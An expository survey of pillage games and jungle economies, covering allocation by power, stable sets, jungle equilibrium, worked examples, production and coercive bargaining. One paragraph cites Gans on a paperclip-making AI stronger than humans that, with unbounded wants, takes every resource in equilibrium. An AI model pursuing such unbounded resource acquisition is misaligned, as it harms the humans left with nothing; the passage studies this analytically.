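# Pillage games and jungle economies: models of allocation by power and what they leave to the weak

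## Property, power and the basic ideas of coalition games

Pillage games and jungle economies are mathematical models of how a group divides its resources when no law protects anyone's property. Each agent (a person, a firm, a state) keeps what it can take and defend. *Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) introduced pillage games, in which any group of agents can seize the wealth of any less powerful group. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) introduced the jungle economy, in which a fixed ranking of individuals determines who can take from whom. Economists have since extended both models, and the versions differ in particular on how much, if anything, an agent with very little power keeps.

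### From owning to holding

Piccione and Rubinstein built the jungle model to mirror the exchange economy of microeconomics textbooks. An exchange economy has a set of agents and a fixed total amount of each good. Each agent has preferences, which rank the bundles of goods it might consume, and an endowment, which is the bundle it owns at the start. An allocation specifies how much of each good every agent holds. It is feasible if the agents' holdings and any unclaimed goods add up to the total. The agents trade at prices they take as given. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and a feasible allocation in which each agent has the bundle it likes best among those it could buy by selling its endowment.

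Any agent in this economy that dislikes the going prices can refuse to trade and keep its endowment, so no one ends up worse off than they began. This guarantee matters a lot to an agent with few other advantages, but it depends entirely on the assumption that property rights are perfectly secure and that enforcing them uses no resources.

Economists usually judge an outcome by whether it is Pareto efficient. An allocation is Pareto efficient if no other feasible allocation would make some agent better off and none worse off. Under standard assumptions, every competitive equilibrium is efficient, a result known as the first welfare theorem. Efficiency is a weak test of an outcome. If all agents always want more, giving everything to one of them is efficient, since any change would leave that agent with less.

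Piccione and Rubinstein keep the goods, agents and preferences of the exchange economy and replace only the endowments, with a ranking of agents by strength. Everyone knows the ranking, and a stronger agent can take anything that a weaker one has. Richter and Rubinstein (2024) retell the model in *No Prices No Games!* and describe an individual in the jungle as holding assets without owning them.

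Suppose there are two agents and two houses, both agents prefer the house by the lake, and the weaker agent lives there. In the exchange economy, the stronger agent can offer its own house in return, but the weaker one refuses and both stay where they are. In the jungle, the stronger agent takes the lake house and the weaker one has to leave. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient, because switching houses would make one of the agents worse off, so the two systems differ here only in who gets the lake house.

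The weak also lose their bargaining position, because having something valuable to offer does not help an agent if others can simply take it. In a housing market, an agent can get a house it wants because somebody else wants the one it already has, possibly through a chain of swaps. Richter and Rubinstein point out that such joint interests determine the order in which agents get their favourite houses in the market, while in the jungle power alone determines it.

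### Domination, the core and the stable set

Agents in the basic jungle act one at a time, but in Jordan's model they can combine. His model draws on the theory of coalition games, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). A coalition is any set of agents acting together, and even a single agent counts as a coalition. The theory leaves out bargaining procedure, such as who makes the first offer and who may reply. In *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, Rowat and Kerber (2014) defend this omission by citing the game theorist Robert Aumann, who argued that the possibilities for combining, promising and threatening decide such contests, and that procedure hardly matters. They add that without strong institutions the agents would fight over the procedure too.

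With procedure gone, the theory compares allocations directly. One allocation dominates another if those who gain from the change are more powerful, before it happens, than those who lose. In the notation of Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023), in *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, allocation $y$ dominates allocation $x$ when

$$\pi(W, x) > \pi(L, x),$$

where $W$ is the set of agents who hold more in $y$ than in $x$, $L$ is the set who hold less, and $\pi$ gives the power of a coalition. Agents whose holdings stay the same take no side. The timing matters because in a pillage game wealth can add to power: the losers resist with everything they hold at the moment of attack, and the winners can't yet count the loot.

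The core is the set of allocations that no other allocation dominates. A stable set is a set of allocations in which no member dominates another (internal stability) and every allocation outside the set is dominated by some member (external stability). Every stable set contains the core, because no member could dominate a core allocation left outside it.

The classic illustration has three players and a pie, which any two players can divide as they like. A coalition's power depends only on how many players it has. In any division, at least one player has a positive slice, and the other two can seize that slice and share it, which makes them both better off. The new division therefore dominates the original. Since this is true of every division, including equal thirds, the core is empty.

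A stable set nevertheless exists. It consists of the three half-and-half splits:

$$\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0\right), \quad \left(\tfrac12, 0, \tfrac12\right), \quad \left(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12\right).$$

Moving from one of these divisions to another takes half the pie from one player, gives it to another, and leaves the third player's share unchanged. Only one player gains, so there is no majority for the change and internal stability holds. For external stability, any division not on the list must give at least two players less than half each, because if two players had half or more, the division would be on the list. Those two both gain by moving to the half-and-half split between themselves.

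The division $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$ can be called stable even though the core is empty and some other division therefore dominates it, because a player who accepts a better offer may later lose everything. Suppose player 3, who has nothing, offers player 2 three quarters of the pie and keeps a quarter. Both gain, and the new division is $(0, \tfrac34, \tfrac14)$. Player 1, who now has nothing, can then offer player 3 a half. Players 1 and 3 both gain, and the division becomes $(\tfrac12, 0, \tfrac12)$. If player 2 foresees ending up with nothing, he turns down the first offer and keeps his half.

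In *What is a VNM stable set, really?*, Nisan (2021) generalizes this reasoning by interpreting a von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) stable set as a shared belief about which outcomes are plausible. An outcome is implausible exactly when some plausible outcome dominates it. Because nobody expects the tempting offer to player 2 to last, it doesn't count against the half-and-half split. Jordan proved a precise result of this kind for pillage games. He showed that every stable set is the core for farsighted agents with suitable shared expectations, where farsighted agents consider what further takings will follow before they join one.

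In each of the example's three stable divisions, one player gets nothing because they are left out of the winning coalition. The three players are identical, so the one left out is no weaker than the others.

The first of the concept's two known defects is that a game can have too many stable sets. MacKenzie, Kerber and Rowat (2015), in *Pillage games with multiple stable sets*, note that the three-player majority game has a continuum of stable sets besides the one made up of the three half-and-half splits. In each of these, one player's share is fixed, possibly at zero, and the other two divide the rest in every possible way. Jordan and Obadia (2015), in *Stable sets in majority pillage games*, study a pillage version in which wealth breaks ties between coalitions of equal size. With three players, its only stable set is the three half-and-half splits. The tie-break rules out the other sets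 because the richer of the two dividing players can now rob the poorer whenever they hold unequal amounts, which violates internal stability. The half-and-half splits are internally stable because moving from one to another would require a player with nothing to rob a player with half.

The other defect is that a game may have no stable set. Nisan recounts that William Lucas proved this in 1967 with a ten-player game. The simplest obstacle is a cycle of three outcomes in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If A is in the set, B must be out. Then nothing in the set dominates C, so C must be in too, which is impossible because C dominates A. Non-existence is common in some pillage games, and in those cases the theory makes no prediction about the weak or the strong.

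### Hobbesian anarchy and the University of the Jungle

Jordan offered pillage games as a model of "Hobbesian anarchy", after the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. *Spatial Pillage Game* (Jung, 2008) describes this as the condition of a society before it has a government to secure property. People have reason to rob one another, so they band together for protection, but then members of the band have reason to turn on each other. It is not obvious that any distribution of wealth could last under these conditions. Jordan proposed that a stable set represents a balance of power that arises from the agents and their holdings, without an outside police force.

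Piccione and Rubinstein wanted to study how power affects the distribution of resources, a subject they thought mainstream economics had neglected. They quote the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who complained in 1994 that the mainstream tradition had almost entirely overlooked crime, war and politics. They also wanted to expose "some of the rhetoric hidden in standard economic theory". To do this, they applied the usual textbook analysis to the jungle, proving that an equilibrium exists and that, under standard assumptions, it is Pareto efficient.

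In his closing comments, Rubinstein says that when he lectures on the model, he asks the audience to imagine the first class of an economics course at the "University of the Jungle". Students there would learn that coercion leads to an efficient allocation, much as students elsewhere learn that markets do. If both systems are efficient, efficiency can't be a reason to prefer the market, and the argument has to be about the starting conditions. Rubinstein adds that someone who thinks the initial wealth is unfair or arbitrary may not favour the market outcome, and someone who thinks the distribution of power reflects brute force would not favour the jungle outcome. He also says that he is not arguing for the jungle.

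### Taking without a fight

Both models make the strong assumption that taking uses up no resources and always succeeds, and that everyone knows in advance who is more powerful. Real theft and war are not like this, and the people who work on these models have several replies to this objection.

Richter and Rubinstein give the most direct account of how power can move property without a fight. The stronger agent comes to the door, and the weaker one, recognising its weakness, moves out. Neither fights because both know how it would end. Rubinstein adds that societies often develop rituals that help people recognise relative power and so avoid the damage conflict causes. Rowat and Kerber collect everyday cases in which merchant ships surrender to pirates, junior staff put up with abuse from their seniors, and opponents of a new government still pay their taxes. They suggest that the words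 "pillage" and "jungle" may mislead because they call to mind clashes between strangers, while the mathematics fits parties who know each other's strength well. Kerber and colleagues give the example of election losers who concede in public and so signal to their supporters not to start a civil war they would lose.

These cases are good evidence for the assumption that people yield when the outcome is clear. They are weaker evidence for unlimited taking, because the loser of an election gives up an office but keeps a house, and the taxpayer hands over a share of income under rules that also bind the government to some degree. The argument also depends on both sides agreeing about who would win, and Rubinstein limits his claim to complete information. When each side privately thinks it might win, the weaker one may resist, and the conflict wastes resources.

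Piccione and Rubinstein also defend the assumption that taking is free and certain on methodological grounds. They argue that the standard exchange model leaves out the costs of trading and of enforcing property rights, so a model meant to mirror it may leave out the costs of coercion. This is fair for a comparison with markets, but it gives no reason to expect taking to be free and certain in any actual setting. Other economists have dropped the assumption and built models of costly conflict.

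### Three meanings of negligible power

"An agent with negligible power" can mean three different things, and the models give each a different answer.

"The weak" can mean the agent of lowest rank. Richter and Rubinstein describe a jungle with a single pie, in which each agent has a favourite size of slice and stronger agents take their slices first. If three agents each want half the pie, the lowest-ranked agent gets nothing. If each wants a quarter, the lowest-ranked agent also gets a quarter.

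It can also mean an agent with no intrinsic strength. In the game that Kerber and colleagues study, a coalition's power is the sum of its members' wealth and intrinsic strengths, where $v$ is an agent's intrinsic strength. An agent with $v = 0$ that holds 0.6 of the wealth has power 0.6, which beats a lone rival with wealth 0.4 and $v = 0.1$, whose power is 0.5. Without its wealth, the same agent has no power.

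Finally, a "weak" agent can be one with too little strength to change which coalition prevails. If three agents have 60, 38 and 2 votes, the one with 2 can't affect which coalition wins, because the first has a majority alone. If they have 49, 49 and 2 votes, any two of them have a majority, as in the pie game. The agent with 2 votes is then as useful a partner as either of the others, though it still ranks last in strength.

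## The jungle equilibrium: the strong choose first and the weak get what is left

In the jungle model, the weakest agent gets whatever the stronger agents can't use. This amount depends on the total available, how many agents are stronger, and how much each of them can consume.

### The model and its equilibrium

Piccione and Rubinstein start with $K$ divisible goods and $N$ agents. The vector $w = (w_1, \dots, w_K)$ gives the total amount of each good. Every agent prefers more of each good to less, but agent $i$ can only consume bundles in its consumption set $X^i$. This set is bounded, so no agent can consume unlimited amounts. It is also convex (an agent that can consume two bundles can consume any mixture of them), and an agent that can consume a bundle can consume any smaller one. Strength ranks the agents from 1, the strongest, to $N$, with no ties.

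A feasible allocation $z = (z^0, z^1, \dots, z^N)$ gives each agent $i$ a bundle $z^i$ in $X^i$ and leaves a pile $z^0$ that nobody has claimed. Together these add up to $w$. The allocation is a jungle equilibrium if no agent $i$ can find a bundle $y^i$ in $X^i$ that it strictly prefers to $z^i$ and that satisfies

$$y^i \le z^i + z^0 \quad \text{or} \quad y^i \le z^i + z^j \text{ for some weaker agent } j.$$

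An agent may add to its holdings from the unclaimed pile or from one weaker agent. Because the definition uses inequalities, the agent may also discard some of its holdings to make room for what it takes.

An equilibrium always exists, and the proof constructs one. Agent 1 takes its best bundle out of everything there is. Agent 2 takes the best bundle it can make from the remainder, and so on down the ranking. In symbols, $\hat z^i$ is agent $i$'s best bundle in the set

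$$\left\{x \in X^i : x \le w - \sum_{j<i} \hat z^j\right\}.$$

This is an equilibrium because agent $i$ cannot gain by seizing goods afterwards. When it chose, its own bundle, the bundles of all weaker agents and the unclaimed pile were all still available. It could therefore have chosen any bundle it can now put together by taking from these, and it chose something at least as good.

### Uniqueness and efficiency

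The definition lets an attacker rob only one victim at a time, but this does not protect the weak in what Piccione and Rubinstein call a smooth jungle, where the allocation from the construction is the only equilibrium. A jungle is smooth if preferences and consumption limits have no kinks or flat stretches that would leave an agent indifferent between mixtures, and if every good both adds to utility and uses up capacity. (Formally, each agent $i$ has a strictly quasiconcave, continuously differentiable utility function with a strictly positive gradient, and a differentiable quasiconvex function, also with a strictly positive gradient, describes the edge of $X^i$.)

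The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some equilibrium agent $i$ could make a better bundle from what the stronger agents leave. That bundle might require goods from several weaker agents. But Piccione and Rubinstein show that in a smooth jungle the agent can also improve its bundle by taking a little more of one good and giving up a little of another. It can get that small amount from a single weaker agent or from the pile, so the allocation was not an equilibrium.

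When preferences have kinks, an agent may want two goods only in combination. If a different victim holds each good, robbing just one of them is not worthwhile. Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017) found in *Pareto efficiency in the jungle* that slightly weaker assumptions allow other equilibria for this sort of reason, and some of these can be inefficient.

The constructed allocation $\hat z$ is Pareto efficient when preferences are strictly convex. Suppose another allocation made someone better off and nobody worse off. Agent 1 has its unique best bundle from everything available, so it must have the same bundle in the new allocation. Agent 2 then faces the same remainder as before, so its bundle can't change either. The same argument applies to each agent down the ranking, so nobody's bundle changes, which contradicts the assumption that someone gained.

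The argument shows only that giving the weakest agent more would make someone stronger worse off. This is true however little the weakest agent has, even if it has nothing.

### A worked example with three agents

In an appendix, Piccione and Rubinstein work out a jungle with two agents and three goods. The total is $w = (1, \tfrac52, 2)$. Each agent can use at most three units of goods in all, and both have the utility function

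$$u(x) = 3x_1 + 2\sqrt{3 + x_2} + 2\sqrt{3 + x_3}.$$

A unit of good 1 always adds 3 to utility. Goods 2 and 3 add at most about 0.58 per unit, and less as the agent gets more of them. Agent 1 therefore takes the whole unit of good 1 and divides its two remaining units of capacity equally between the other goods, ending with $(1, 1, 1)$. Agent 2 takes everything left, $(0, \tfrac32, 1)$, which fits within its capacity.

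If a third, weakest agent with the same tastes and capacity joins, the other two agents' allocations don't change. Agent 3 gets $(0, 0, 0)$ because the two stronger agents can use six units between them and there are only five and a half.

This allocation is efficient, but so is an equal three-way split, because the agents are identical and value each additional unit of goods 2 and 3 less than the last.

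Agent 3 gets something only once the total exceeds six units:

| Total available | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, \tfrac52, 2)$ | $(1, 1, 1)$ | $(0, \tfrac32, 1)$ | $(0, 0, 0)$ |
| $(1, 3, 2)$ | $(1, 1, 1)$ | $(0, 2, 1)$ | $(0, 0, 0)$ |
| $(1, 3, 3)$ | $(1, 1, 1)$ | $(0, \tfrac32, \tfrac32)$ | $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ |
| $(1, 4, 4)$ | $(1, 1, 1)$ | $(0, \tfrac32, \tfrac32)$ | $(0, \tfrac32, \tfrac32)$ |

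The same reasoning gives a general rule. If agent $i$ can use $c_i$ units in all and there are $T$ units in total, the weakest of $n$ agents gets

$$\min\left\{c_n,\ \max\left(0,\ T - \sum_{i<n} c_i\right)\right\}.$$

The single-pie jungle of Richter and Rubinstein follows the same pattern. The strongest agents get all they want, at most one agent after them gets part of what it wants, and the rest get nothing.

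The formula also implies that a richer society need not be better for the weakest agent. Doubling the total may take that agent from nothing to as much as it can use if the stronger agents' capacities stay the same, but it still gets nothing if their capacities double too.

The rule depends only on the number of units, not on which goods they are. In the last row of the table, agent 3 is full but has none of good 1, which is worth several times as much per unit as the others. No increase in goods 2 and 3 would change that. Agent 3 would get some of good 1 only if there were more than six units of it, because agents 1 and 2 would each fill their entire capacity with it first.

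### Houses, and the same agents in a market

Piccione and Rubinstein also apply the model to houses, of which each agent can use only one. There are as many houses as agents, and no agent is indifferent between any two houses. The equilibrium is again unique, and it matches the outcome of serial dictatorship, a standard procedure in which agents pick in a fixed order from what remains. The weakest agent always gets a house because there are enough for everyone, but would get none if there were one fewer.

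Agents can reach the jungle equilibrium without anyone organising the order in which they choose. Richter and Rubinstein describe a process in which all agents start out homeless. In each round, every homeless agent goes to its favourite house among those that are empty or occupied by a weaker agent, and the strongest claimant stays. With $n$ agents, the process reaches the equilibrium within $n$ rounds. A weak agent may move into a house early on and have to leave when a stronger agent arrives.

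The textbook *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory* has a chapter, *Welfare Properties of “Jungle” Exchange*, with an example of how much the rules can matter to the weakest. Four agents each start in the house that has their number. Agent 1 is the strongest and agent 4 the weakest in the jungle, while in the market they can only trade.

| Agent | Preferred houses, best first | Jungle outcome | Market outcome |
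|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 3, 4 | House 2 (first choice) | House 1 (second choice) |
| 2 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | House 4 (first choice) | House 4 (first choice) |
| 3 | 1, 3, 2, 4 | House 1 (first choice) | House 3 (second choice) |
| 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 | House 3 (last choice) | House 2 (first choice) |

Agent 4 does well in the market because it starts with house 4, which agent 2 wants most, and agent 2 starts with the house agent 4 wants most, so they swap. In the jungle, agent 2 takes house 4 and gives nothing in return. Both outcomes are efficient.

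A weak agent can still be content in a jungle if it has unusual tastes, because stronger agents don't want the same things. *The Jungle Tale and the Market Tale* (Rubinstein, 2012) describes six warriors choosing among six homesteads. By the time the weakest chooses, only the one with a nightclub is left, and it happens to be the one he wanted most. A weak agent is most at risk when it needs what everyone else wants.

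A market doesn't necessarily protect the weak either. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a chief owns all the houses and cares only about gold, while each merchant has some gold and wants a house. The richest merchant gets its favourite house, the next richest gets its favourite of those left, and the poorest gets the last one. This is the jungle outcome with wealth in place of strength. In the textbook example, agent 4 was protected because it initially owned something that another agent wanted.

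Every efficient allocation of houses is the jungle equilibrium for some ranking of the agents. This corresponds to the second welfare theorem for markets, by which a planner can, under suitable assumptions, reach any efficient allocation by redistributing endowments and then letting people trade. The parallel fails for divisible goods, because there are finitely many rankings and infinitely many efficient allocations. In the three-agent example with the original total, no ranking produces the equal split, and the last-ranked agent gets nothing. In closing comments of his own, Piccione adds that if nobody can redistribute power in the jungle, nobody can redistribute resources either.

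### Are the strong also rich?

Comparing the wealth of stronger and weaker agents requires a way to value what they hold. Piccione and Rubinstein look for competitive prices at which every agent would choose to keep its jungle bundle. When the goods are houses, such prices always exist, and there is always a set of them at which a stronger agent's house costs more than a weaker agent's. But if the strongest agent's favourite house is the one everybody else likes least, there are also equilibrium prices at which the strongest agent is the poorest.

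Richter and Rubinstein give an example with four agents and two clubs, $a$ and $b$, that have two places each. The strongest agent prefers $a$ and the others prefer $b$. In equilibrium, the strongest joins $a$, the next two take the places in $b$, and the weakest is left with $a$. The weakest would switch to $b$ if it could afford to, so membership of $b$ must cost more than membership of $a$. So at any supporting prices the strongest agent is as poor as the weakest, despite getting its first choice.

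When agents have the same preferences and the same consumption sets, a stronger agent's bundle is worth at least as much as a weaker one's at any supporting prices. But such prices may not exist, and the two-agent version of the worked example has none. Agent 1 holds one unit each of goods 2 and 3 and values them equally at the margin, so it will keep both only if their prices are equal. But at equal prices agent 2, which has spare capacity and holds $\tfrac32$ units of good 2 and 1 of good 3, would want to trade some of good 2 for good 3.

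Piccione and Rubinstein therefore use a sequence of prices along which each agent's demand approaches its jungle bundle. In the example, the price of good 1 stays at 1 while the prices of goods 2 and 3 fall towards zero, with $p_2/p_3$ fixed at $2\sqrt2/3$, so the value of agent 2's bundle, measured in good 1, approaches zero. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that this construction works for every smooth jungle. Goods that a stronger agent uses up become infinitely expensive relative to goods that only a weaker agent uses up, so the stronger agent becomes infinitely richer than the weaker one. The gap between ranks thus looks much larger when bundles are valued at market prices than when their units are counted.

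### Production

To allow for production, Piccione and Rubinstein replace the fixed total $w$ with a set $Y$ of all the bundles the economy can produce. Agents then make claims on output. To upset an equilibrium, an agent must propose a new plan for production and distribution that makes that agent better off and reduces the claims of at most one weaker agent. An equilibrium exists and, in a smooth jungle, is again unique and efficient.

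The result also assumes that if $Y$ allows the economy to produce more of one good, the economy can do so by cutting back any single other good that it is producing. This assumption holds if all goods require some of the same input, such as labour, and more of that input always yields more output. It fails if one input makes good 1, another makes good 2, and good 3 requires both.

A new plan can reassign the labour of agents stronger than the one proposing it, as long as their consumption stays the same, which Piccione and Rubinstein admit can be problematic. Piccione adds that it isn't clear how firms would operate where ownership has no meaning. He also doubts that production would be efficient if the strong chose the inputs. Suppose the strongest agent wants ten loaves and can have them baked over either straw, which nobody needs, or firewood, which the next agent needs for heating. It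 gets its loaves either way, so it has no reason to choose the straw.

Production can also leave a weak agent worse off than having nothing. In the basic jungle the worst outcome is an empty bundle, because the strong take goods but never demand work. Carbajal, Gallardo and Martinelli (2026), in *The Market and the Jungle*, let stronger agents dictate what weaker ones produce. In one of their examples, agent 1 wants one unit of a good that only agents 2 and 3 can supply, and producing it lowers their payoffs. Agent 1 gets the unit and a payoff of 1. If agent 3, the weakest, can make the good without any inputs, agent 2 leaves the work to agent 3, whose payoff is $-1$, compared with 0 for doing nothing. If agent 3 needs an input that agent 1 would rather not give up, agent 2 has to do the work and gets $-1$, while agent 3 gets 0, so agent 3 benefits from being less useful to the stronger agents.

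Both outcomes are Pareto efficient, because any relief for the worker would leave agent 1 with less than it wants. But the payoffs add up to zero. If agent 2 supplied only half a unit, agent 1 would get $\tfrac34$ and agent 2 $-\tfrac14$, for a total of $\tfrac12$. From the second half-unit, agent 1 gains only $\tfrac14$ while agent 2 loses $\tfrac34$, so a jungle can push work beyond the point where it is worthwhile overall. Carbajal and colleagues show that when occupations are fixed, a market with money, in which agent 1 would have to pay for the work, always reaches the highest possible total, while the jungle need not. Markets and jungles may both be Pareto efficient, but this difference weakens the parallel between them, at least where people can measure gains and losses in money.

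### Does the strongest agent ever stop?

In the exchange version of the model, the weakest agent can get something only because consumption is bounded. Without the bound, agent 1 would take all of $w$ and everyone else would have nothing. Piccione and Rubinstein say this equilibrium would be uninteresting, and the textbook chapter calls it "trivial and degenerate".

They defend the bound by arguing that there are physical limits to what a person can consume. They accept that people's desire for wealth has no such limit. But they think it would be a mistake to model the desire for ever more wealth in the same way as the desire to satisfy basic needs, because people want great wealth to influence what society does with its resources, to show off, or to gain status. They leave these motives out and point out that standard market models do the same.

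I find the defence only partly convincing. Nobody can eat a thousand dinners, but an agent that wants influence over how society allocates its resources has a reason to take dinners it will never eat, and nothing in the jungle stops it. The comparison with market models doesn't remove this problem. Satiation is the only protection other agents have in the jungle, while in a market even an agent with unlimited wants has to pay for what it gets, so the others keep at least the value of what they started with.

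In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) adds to the jungle an AI that is stronger than any human and wants resources for making paperclips. If the AI would still gain from a little more when it already held everything, it takes everything in the only equilibrium. If it wants less than the total, something remains for humans. Gans notes that the amount it wants may grow, because a paperclip maker that can use only certain metals with existing methods can invest in ways to use other materials. Whether actual AI agents would have bounded wants is a separate question.

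One could instead read the bound as a limit on how much an agent can protect. Even a greedy agent then stops taking goods once it can't guard more of them. Piccione and Rubinstein allow this reading but warn that it undermines the efficiency result, since agents may still want goods they can't hold.

A limit on how many others an agent can attack may also spare the weak. *The curse of wealth and power* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2004) studies agents who always want more wealth. Each can seize the holdings of at most one weaker agent, at a small cost, and all agents choose their targets at the same time. An attacker also gets whatever its victim has seized. Suppose there are three agents whose initial wealth rises with strength. Agent 1, the strongest, attacks agent 2, the richer target. Agent 2 expects to lose everything, so it has no reason to attack agent 3. Agent 2 ends with nothing, and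 agent 3, the weakest, keeps what it had. If agent 1 could attack twice, it would also rob agent 3 whenever agent 3's wealth exceeded the cost.

In the closing comments of the 2007 paper, Rubinstein answers other objections to treating the jungle as a serious rival to the market. One is that markets give people a reason to produce. He replies that jungles give people a reason to become strong, which helps a society defend itself against invaders. Strength does help against outside enemies, but only rank counts inside the jungle, so nobody's share changes if everyone becomes twice as strong. Another objection is that labour should be exempt from seizure, and he responds by citing the long history of slavery. In his 2012 version of the lecture, he repeats that he is not recommending the jungle, which is "not to my liking either".

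## Jungles with trade, threats and accepted justifications

In the basic jungle, a weak agent gets what the stronger ones leave and can't improve its position by trading, risking a fight or appealing to a rule. Economists have since added each of these to the model. The additions sometimes help the weak, but bargaining can also leave a weak agent worse off than coercion alone would.

### When the strong keep what they don't need

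Houba and colleagues use left and right shoes to show how the weak can keep goods that the strong want only in combination. An agent with $x_1$ left shoes and $x_2$ right shoes has utility $\min\{x_1, x_2\}$ (Leontief preferences). If one weak agent has a left shoe and another has a right shoe, a strong agent that has no shoes and can rob only one of them takes nothing.

Keeping goods in this way need not help the weak. In one example from Houba and colleagues, there is one unit each of three goods, which both agents can use only in equal amounts. Agent 1, the stronger, has $(1, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, agent 2 has $(0, \tfrac12, 0)$, and half a unit of good 3 lies unclaimed. Agent 1 would need more of both good 2 and good 3 to benefit, but these are in different places, so it takes neither. Agent 2 can't use its half unit of good 2 alone. This is inefficient, because agent 1 could give away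 half a unit of good 1 at no loss, and agent 2 could then combine it with its own good 2 and the unclaimed good 3.

If agents may rob several victims at once, agent 1 takes everything. Houba and colleagues prove that the equilibria are then exactly the allocations that result when agents choose in order of strength. But these can be inefficient too. Suppose there are two units of good 1 and one unit of good 2. Agent 1 again has utility $\min\{x_1, x_2\}$, so it can use one unit of each, while agent 2 has utility $\sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2}$. For every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which

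$$\text{agent 1 has } (1+\varepsilon,\ 1) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{agent 2 has } (1-\varepsilon,\ 0).$$

Agent 1's utility is 1 in all of these equilibria. Agent 2's utility is $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Only the equilibrium with $\varepsilon = 0$ is efficient, and agent 1 can reach it from any of the others by giving away its surplus.

Sometimes a gift isn't enough and the agents need to trade. Suppose there is one unit of each good, and agent 1 can hold only one unit in total and doesn't care which good it is. If agent 1 takes all of good 2, agent 2 gets all of good 1 and has a utility of 1. Agent 2 prefers a mixture, so swapping half a unit of good 1 for half a unit of good 2 raises its utility to about 1.41 and leaves agent 1 as well off as before.

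Houba and colleagues leave open whether agent 1 has any reason to make the gift or the trade. Agent 2 can't offer anything useful in return. In the gift example, agent 2 has only the good that agent 1 already has too much of, and in the trade example, agent 1 has no room for more. Agent 1 would give up the surplus if guarding it took even a little effort, but would keep all of it if holding it in reserve brought even a small benefit. The weak can therefore count on leftovers only if the strong have a reason to give up what they don't use.

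Houba and colleagues compare the jungle with John Locke's conditions for legitimate property. Locke held that owners must not let things go to waste, and that anyone who takes from the common stock must leave "enough, and as good" for others. An efficient jungle meets the first condition but violates the second.

In *Pareto-minimality in the jungle*, Crettez (2020) examines whether the jungle treats people as badly as possible. An allocation is Pareto-minimal if no change could make one agent worse off without making another better off. Jungle equilibria are not always Pareto-minimal, because the strong take what they want but don't harm others for the sake of it. For example, if two agents prefer different houses, each gets its favourite, and swapping the houses would hurt both.

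Crettez also allows some agents to be equally strong, and finds that equilibria still exist but may be neither unique nor efficient. For example, two equally strong agents might each live in the house the other prefers. Neither can evict the other, so both may stay where they are even though both would gain from a swap. Equal strength thus gives an agent something like a property right, which gives others a reason to trade.

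### Coercion as a threat

*Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box* (Houba and Luttens, 2025) combines coercion and trade in one model. An Edgeworth box is a diagram of all the ways to divide two goods between two agents. In the model, allocations that give the stronger agent relatively little are contested, and the stronger agent can replace any contested allocation with any other. Property rights secure the remaining allocations. An equilibrium is an allocation at which the stronger agent can't gain by further coercion and the two agents can't both gain by trading.

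In their worked example, there are four units of each good. Agent 1, the stronger, has bundle $(x_1, x_2)$ and agent 2 has $(y_1, y_2)$. Their utilities are

$$u_1 = x_1 x_2 \quad \text{and} \quad u_2 = \sqrt{y_1} + \sqrt{y_2}.$$

An allocation is contested if $4x_1 + 3x_2 \le 16$. The efficient allocations are those in which each agent has equal amounts of the two goods. Such an allocation is contested if agent 1 has at most $\tfrac{16}{7}$, or about 2.29, units of each good. In every equilibrium, therefore, agent 1 has more than that and agent 2 has less than about 1.71 units of each good. In one equilibrium, agent 1 has everything and agent 2 has nothing.

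To narrow this range, Houba and Luttens suppose that agent 1 first uses coercion and the two agents then bargain. If agent 1 started with nothing and no trade were to follow, it would choose the contested allocation it likes best, which is the jungle allocation. Agent 1 then has $(2, \tfrac83)$, with a utility of $\tfrac{16}{3}$, and agent 2 has $(2, \tfrac43)$. But both agents can gain from trade. At the margin, agent 1 would give up to 1.33 units of good 2 for a unit of good 1, and agent 2 would accept as little as about 0.82.

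Whatever agent 1 imposes by coercion becomes the fallback, which is what each agent has if bargaining fails. Neither agent will accept a deal worse than its fallback. Agent 1 therefore chooses the fallback with the final deal in mind, and its best choice depends on which agent has more bargaining power.

If agent 2 can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will offer agent 1 just enough to match agent 1's fallback. Agent 1 then wants the fallback it values most, which is the jungle allocation. After trading, agent 1 has $\sqrt{16/3}$, or about 2.31, units of each good, which it values as much as the jungle allocation. Agent 2 gets the remaining 1.69 units of each.

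If agent 1 makes the offer instead, agent 2 ends up no better off than at the fallback, so agent 1 wants the fallback that is worst for agent 2. Among contested allocations, this is the one that gives agent 2 three units of good 1 and none of good 2, for a utility of $\sqrt3$. Agent 2 would get the same utility from 0.75 units of each good, so agent 1 offers that.

| Who makes the offer | Agent 2's bundle after coercion | Agent 2's bundle after trade | Agent 1's bundle after trade |
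|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 | $(2,\ 1.33)$ | $(1.69,\ 1.69)$ | $(2.31,\ 2.31)$ |
| Agent 1 | $(3,\ 0)$ | $(0.75,\ 0.75)$ | $(3.25,\ 3.25)$ |

When agent 1 makes the offer, its fallback is $(1, 4)$, which gives it a utility of only 4. It accepts a fallback that is worse for itself than the jungle allocation because that fallback is also much worse for agent 2. When both agents have some bargaining power, the fallback lies between $(1, 4)$ and the jungle allocation. Any bargaining power for agent 1 moves the fallback away from the jungle allocation, so Houba and Luttens conclude that trade rarely begins there.

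For agent 2, the weaker agent, the choice of fallback matters much more than bargaining skill. If agent 1 had to start from the jungle allocation, agent 2 would end up with between 1.65 and 1.69 units of each good, no matter who made the offer. Agent 2's share can fall to 0.75 units only because agent 1 may choose a fallback designed to hurt agent 2.

The figure of 0.75 also depends on agent 1 being unable to change its threat. If bargaining failed, agent 1 would prefer to use coercion again to move from $(1, 4)$ to the jungle allocation. If agent 2 expected this, it could refuse any offer below 1.65 units of each good. Houba and Luttens rule this out by assuming that coercion ends before bargaining starts. They follow John Nash's 1953 model of bargaining, in which the threats the parties choose at the start determine what happens if they fail to agree.

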